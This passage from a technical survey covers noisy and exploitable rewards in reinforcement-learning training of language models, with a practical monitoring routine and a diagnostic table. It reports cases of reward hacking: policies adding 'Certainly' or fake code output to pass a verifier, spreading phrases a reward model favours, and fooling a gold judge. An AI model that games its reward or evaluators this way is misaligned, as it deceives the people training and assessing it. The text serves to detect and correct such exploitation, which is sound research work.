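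With a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, S-GRPO averaged 49.7% on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for Dr. GRPO and 46.3% for GRPO. Each figure is the mean of a run's three best checkpoints. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of rewards at random. S-GRPO improved, while GRPO showed no meaningful learning in 100 steps. Since J was still 0.6, the theory predicts slower learning rather than none, so GRPO might have improved in a longer run.

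However, S-GRPO discounts rare successes on hard prompts, which may be the most useful responses to learn from. A developer also has to choose p. Shen and colleagues found that 0.10 gave faster early progress with a temporary dip, while 0.15 gave slower, steadier improvement. For graded scores, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) similarly objects that GRPO's standardisation treats reliable and unreliable scores alike, and proposes a reward model that takes uncertainty into account.

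### Errors that the policy learns to trigger

Neither method protects against an error that the policy can learn to trigger. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained policies on arithmetic problems and added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Randomly flipping the verifier's judgments mostly delayed learning. When the verifier also passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy added the word to mostly correct solutions and its accuracy levelled off too early. When the trigger was "python", the policy learned to write code-like text with invented output, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Only a very small share of wrong answers passed at the start, so a check before training would have made this verifier look safe.

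Such a collapse can happen quickly. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the verifier accepted 69.5% of a policy's answers before GRPO began, although 30.5% were correct. After the policy had trained on only 320 sampled responses, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, and 2.2% were correct.

Baldo and colleagues respond to exploits as they appear. Their method, Dynalize, keeps a changing list of penalties alongside the reward model:

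1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, two from each of 16 groups, with their scores and the signs of their advantages.
2. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour and can add one new penalty to the list. The pattern must occur in at least two groups.
3. A smaller judge checks every new response against the list, and each penalty that applies lowers the reward by 0.5.
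4. The training code removes a penalty when none of the sampled responses trigger it any more.

For the counselling policy described earlier, Dynalize raised the peak MindEval score from 3.69 to 3.92 and the final score from 3.37 to 3.80. In creative writing, the final benchmark score was 60.5 with penalties and 54.8 without. The penalized patterns were often harmless in a single response but damaging when they spread across many. Without penalties, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

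The researchers also tried to remove the weaknesses from the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs that contrasted good responses with ones showing the discovered patterns, retrained the model and started a new run. The policy exploited the new model too, mostly through different patterns. Accuracy on the reward model's test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and did not show that the new model could still be exploited. The researchers retrained the reward model only once, before the run, whereas in the more successful experiment on TL;DR it was retrained repeatedly during the run.

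Dynalize can only penalise behaviour that has already appeared, and the judge has to read every response. The penalty also can't correct a group in which every response triggers it, a limitation it shares with the language check for translations.

### A monitoring routine

All of these methods depend on noticing a problem while some responses are still good. A practical routine combines low-compute measurements at every step with less frequent checks against a reference scorer.

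1. At every step, log the average reward, the KL divergence from the starting policy, response length, the spread of scores within groups, and the shares of groups with tied scores and of responses with the top score.
2. Every five to ten steps, read about 32 responses from different groups along with their advantages. Look for repeated openings, formats or phrases among the responses that the update reinforces, and for extreme scores.
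3. Every 50 steps, save a checkpoint and have the reference scorer relabel a fresh sample of groups. Calculate the average reference score, pairwise accuracy, advantage-sign errors and the correlation within groups, as in the checks before training.
4. At longer intervals, and before any major decision, have people judge a small part of the sample.

For the third step, 64 groups of eight responses are enough to estimate pairwise accuracy to within about 3.5 percentage points when the scorer is close to guessing. That is enough to detect a fall from 65% to 55%, but not a fall of two or three points. The responses must come from the current policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends monitoring accuracy on held-out preferences, but that accuracy can't change during the run if the reward model and the held-out pairs both stay the same.

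Fifty steps is a reasonable interval when labels are expensive, and it matches the schedule in the TL;DR experiments. When a program can check the answers, testing more often takes little extra effort. *Beyond the Stability-Exploration Dilemma* (2026) tested a GRPO policy every ten steps. At step 240, the policy's accuracy on the evaluation set dropped from about 75% to 58.4%, while its accuracy on the training samples stayed high. A sudden rise in reward or KL divergence is a good reason to relabel a sample early.

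| Pattern | Likely problem | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is low from the start and stays level, while the reference score rises slowly | Misranking | Average repeated judgments, compare responses within the group, or replace the scorer |
| Tied groups and top scores become more common, while the reference score stops rising | Saturation | Use a finer scale or comparisons, harder prompts, or stronger anchors |
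| Accuracy falls and sign errors increase as KL divergence grows; reward rises while the reference score falls | Drift | Return to the best checkpoint and retrain the reward model on newly labelled responses; then consider a stronger KL penalty or SignCert-PO |
| One phrase, format or language spreads among reinforced responses | Drift through a specific exploit | Add a rule or penalty while groups still contain responses without the pattern |

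Scoring the same responses repeatedly shows which remedy for misranking to try. If the scores vary, averaging them or giving noisy groups less weight can help. If they barely vary but the order is still wrong, the developer needs comparisons within the group or a different scorer.

Saturated rewards can be mistaken for success. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the verifier also accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50 it passed nearly every wrong answer, so almost every response had the same reward and learning stalled. If the reference score is also near its maximum, the policy has learned those prompts and needs harder ones. If the reference score is much lower, the scorer has stopped distinguishing good responses from bad ones.

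If the policy has drifted, the developer should return to an earlier checkpoint, because a collapsed policy may no longer produce enough good responses to reinforce. One workable rule is to stop training when the reference score is below its best value by more than the margin of error at two checks in a row. The developer should choose the checkpoint using one set of prompts and report its quality on another, since the best of many noisy scores usually overstates quality.

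The decision to stop training should be based on the reference score, with ranking accuracy helping to explain why that score changed. In the Pythia 1B experiments, raising SignCert-PO's quantile from 0.4 to 0.5 increased the proxy's average accuracy from 62.8% to 64.6% but lowered the win rate from 60.0% to 53.4%. A reward model can stay accurate because the policy has hardly changed, in which case the policy hasn't learned much.

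The reference scorer can also fail. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that were trained with reasoning judges and produced responses that also fooled the gold judge, with a win rate of almost 90% on a creative writing benchmark. A second reference scorer from a different model family makes such failures easier to find.
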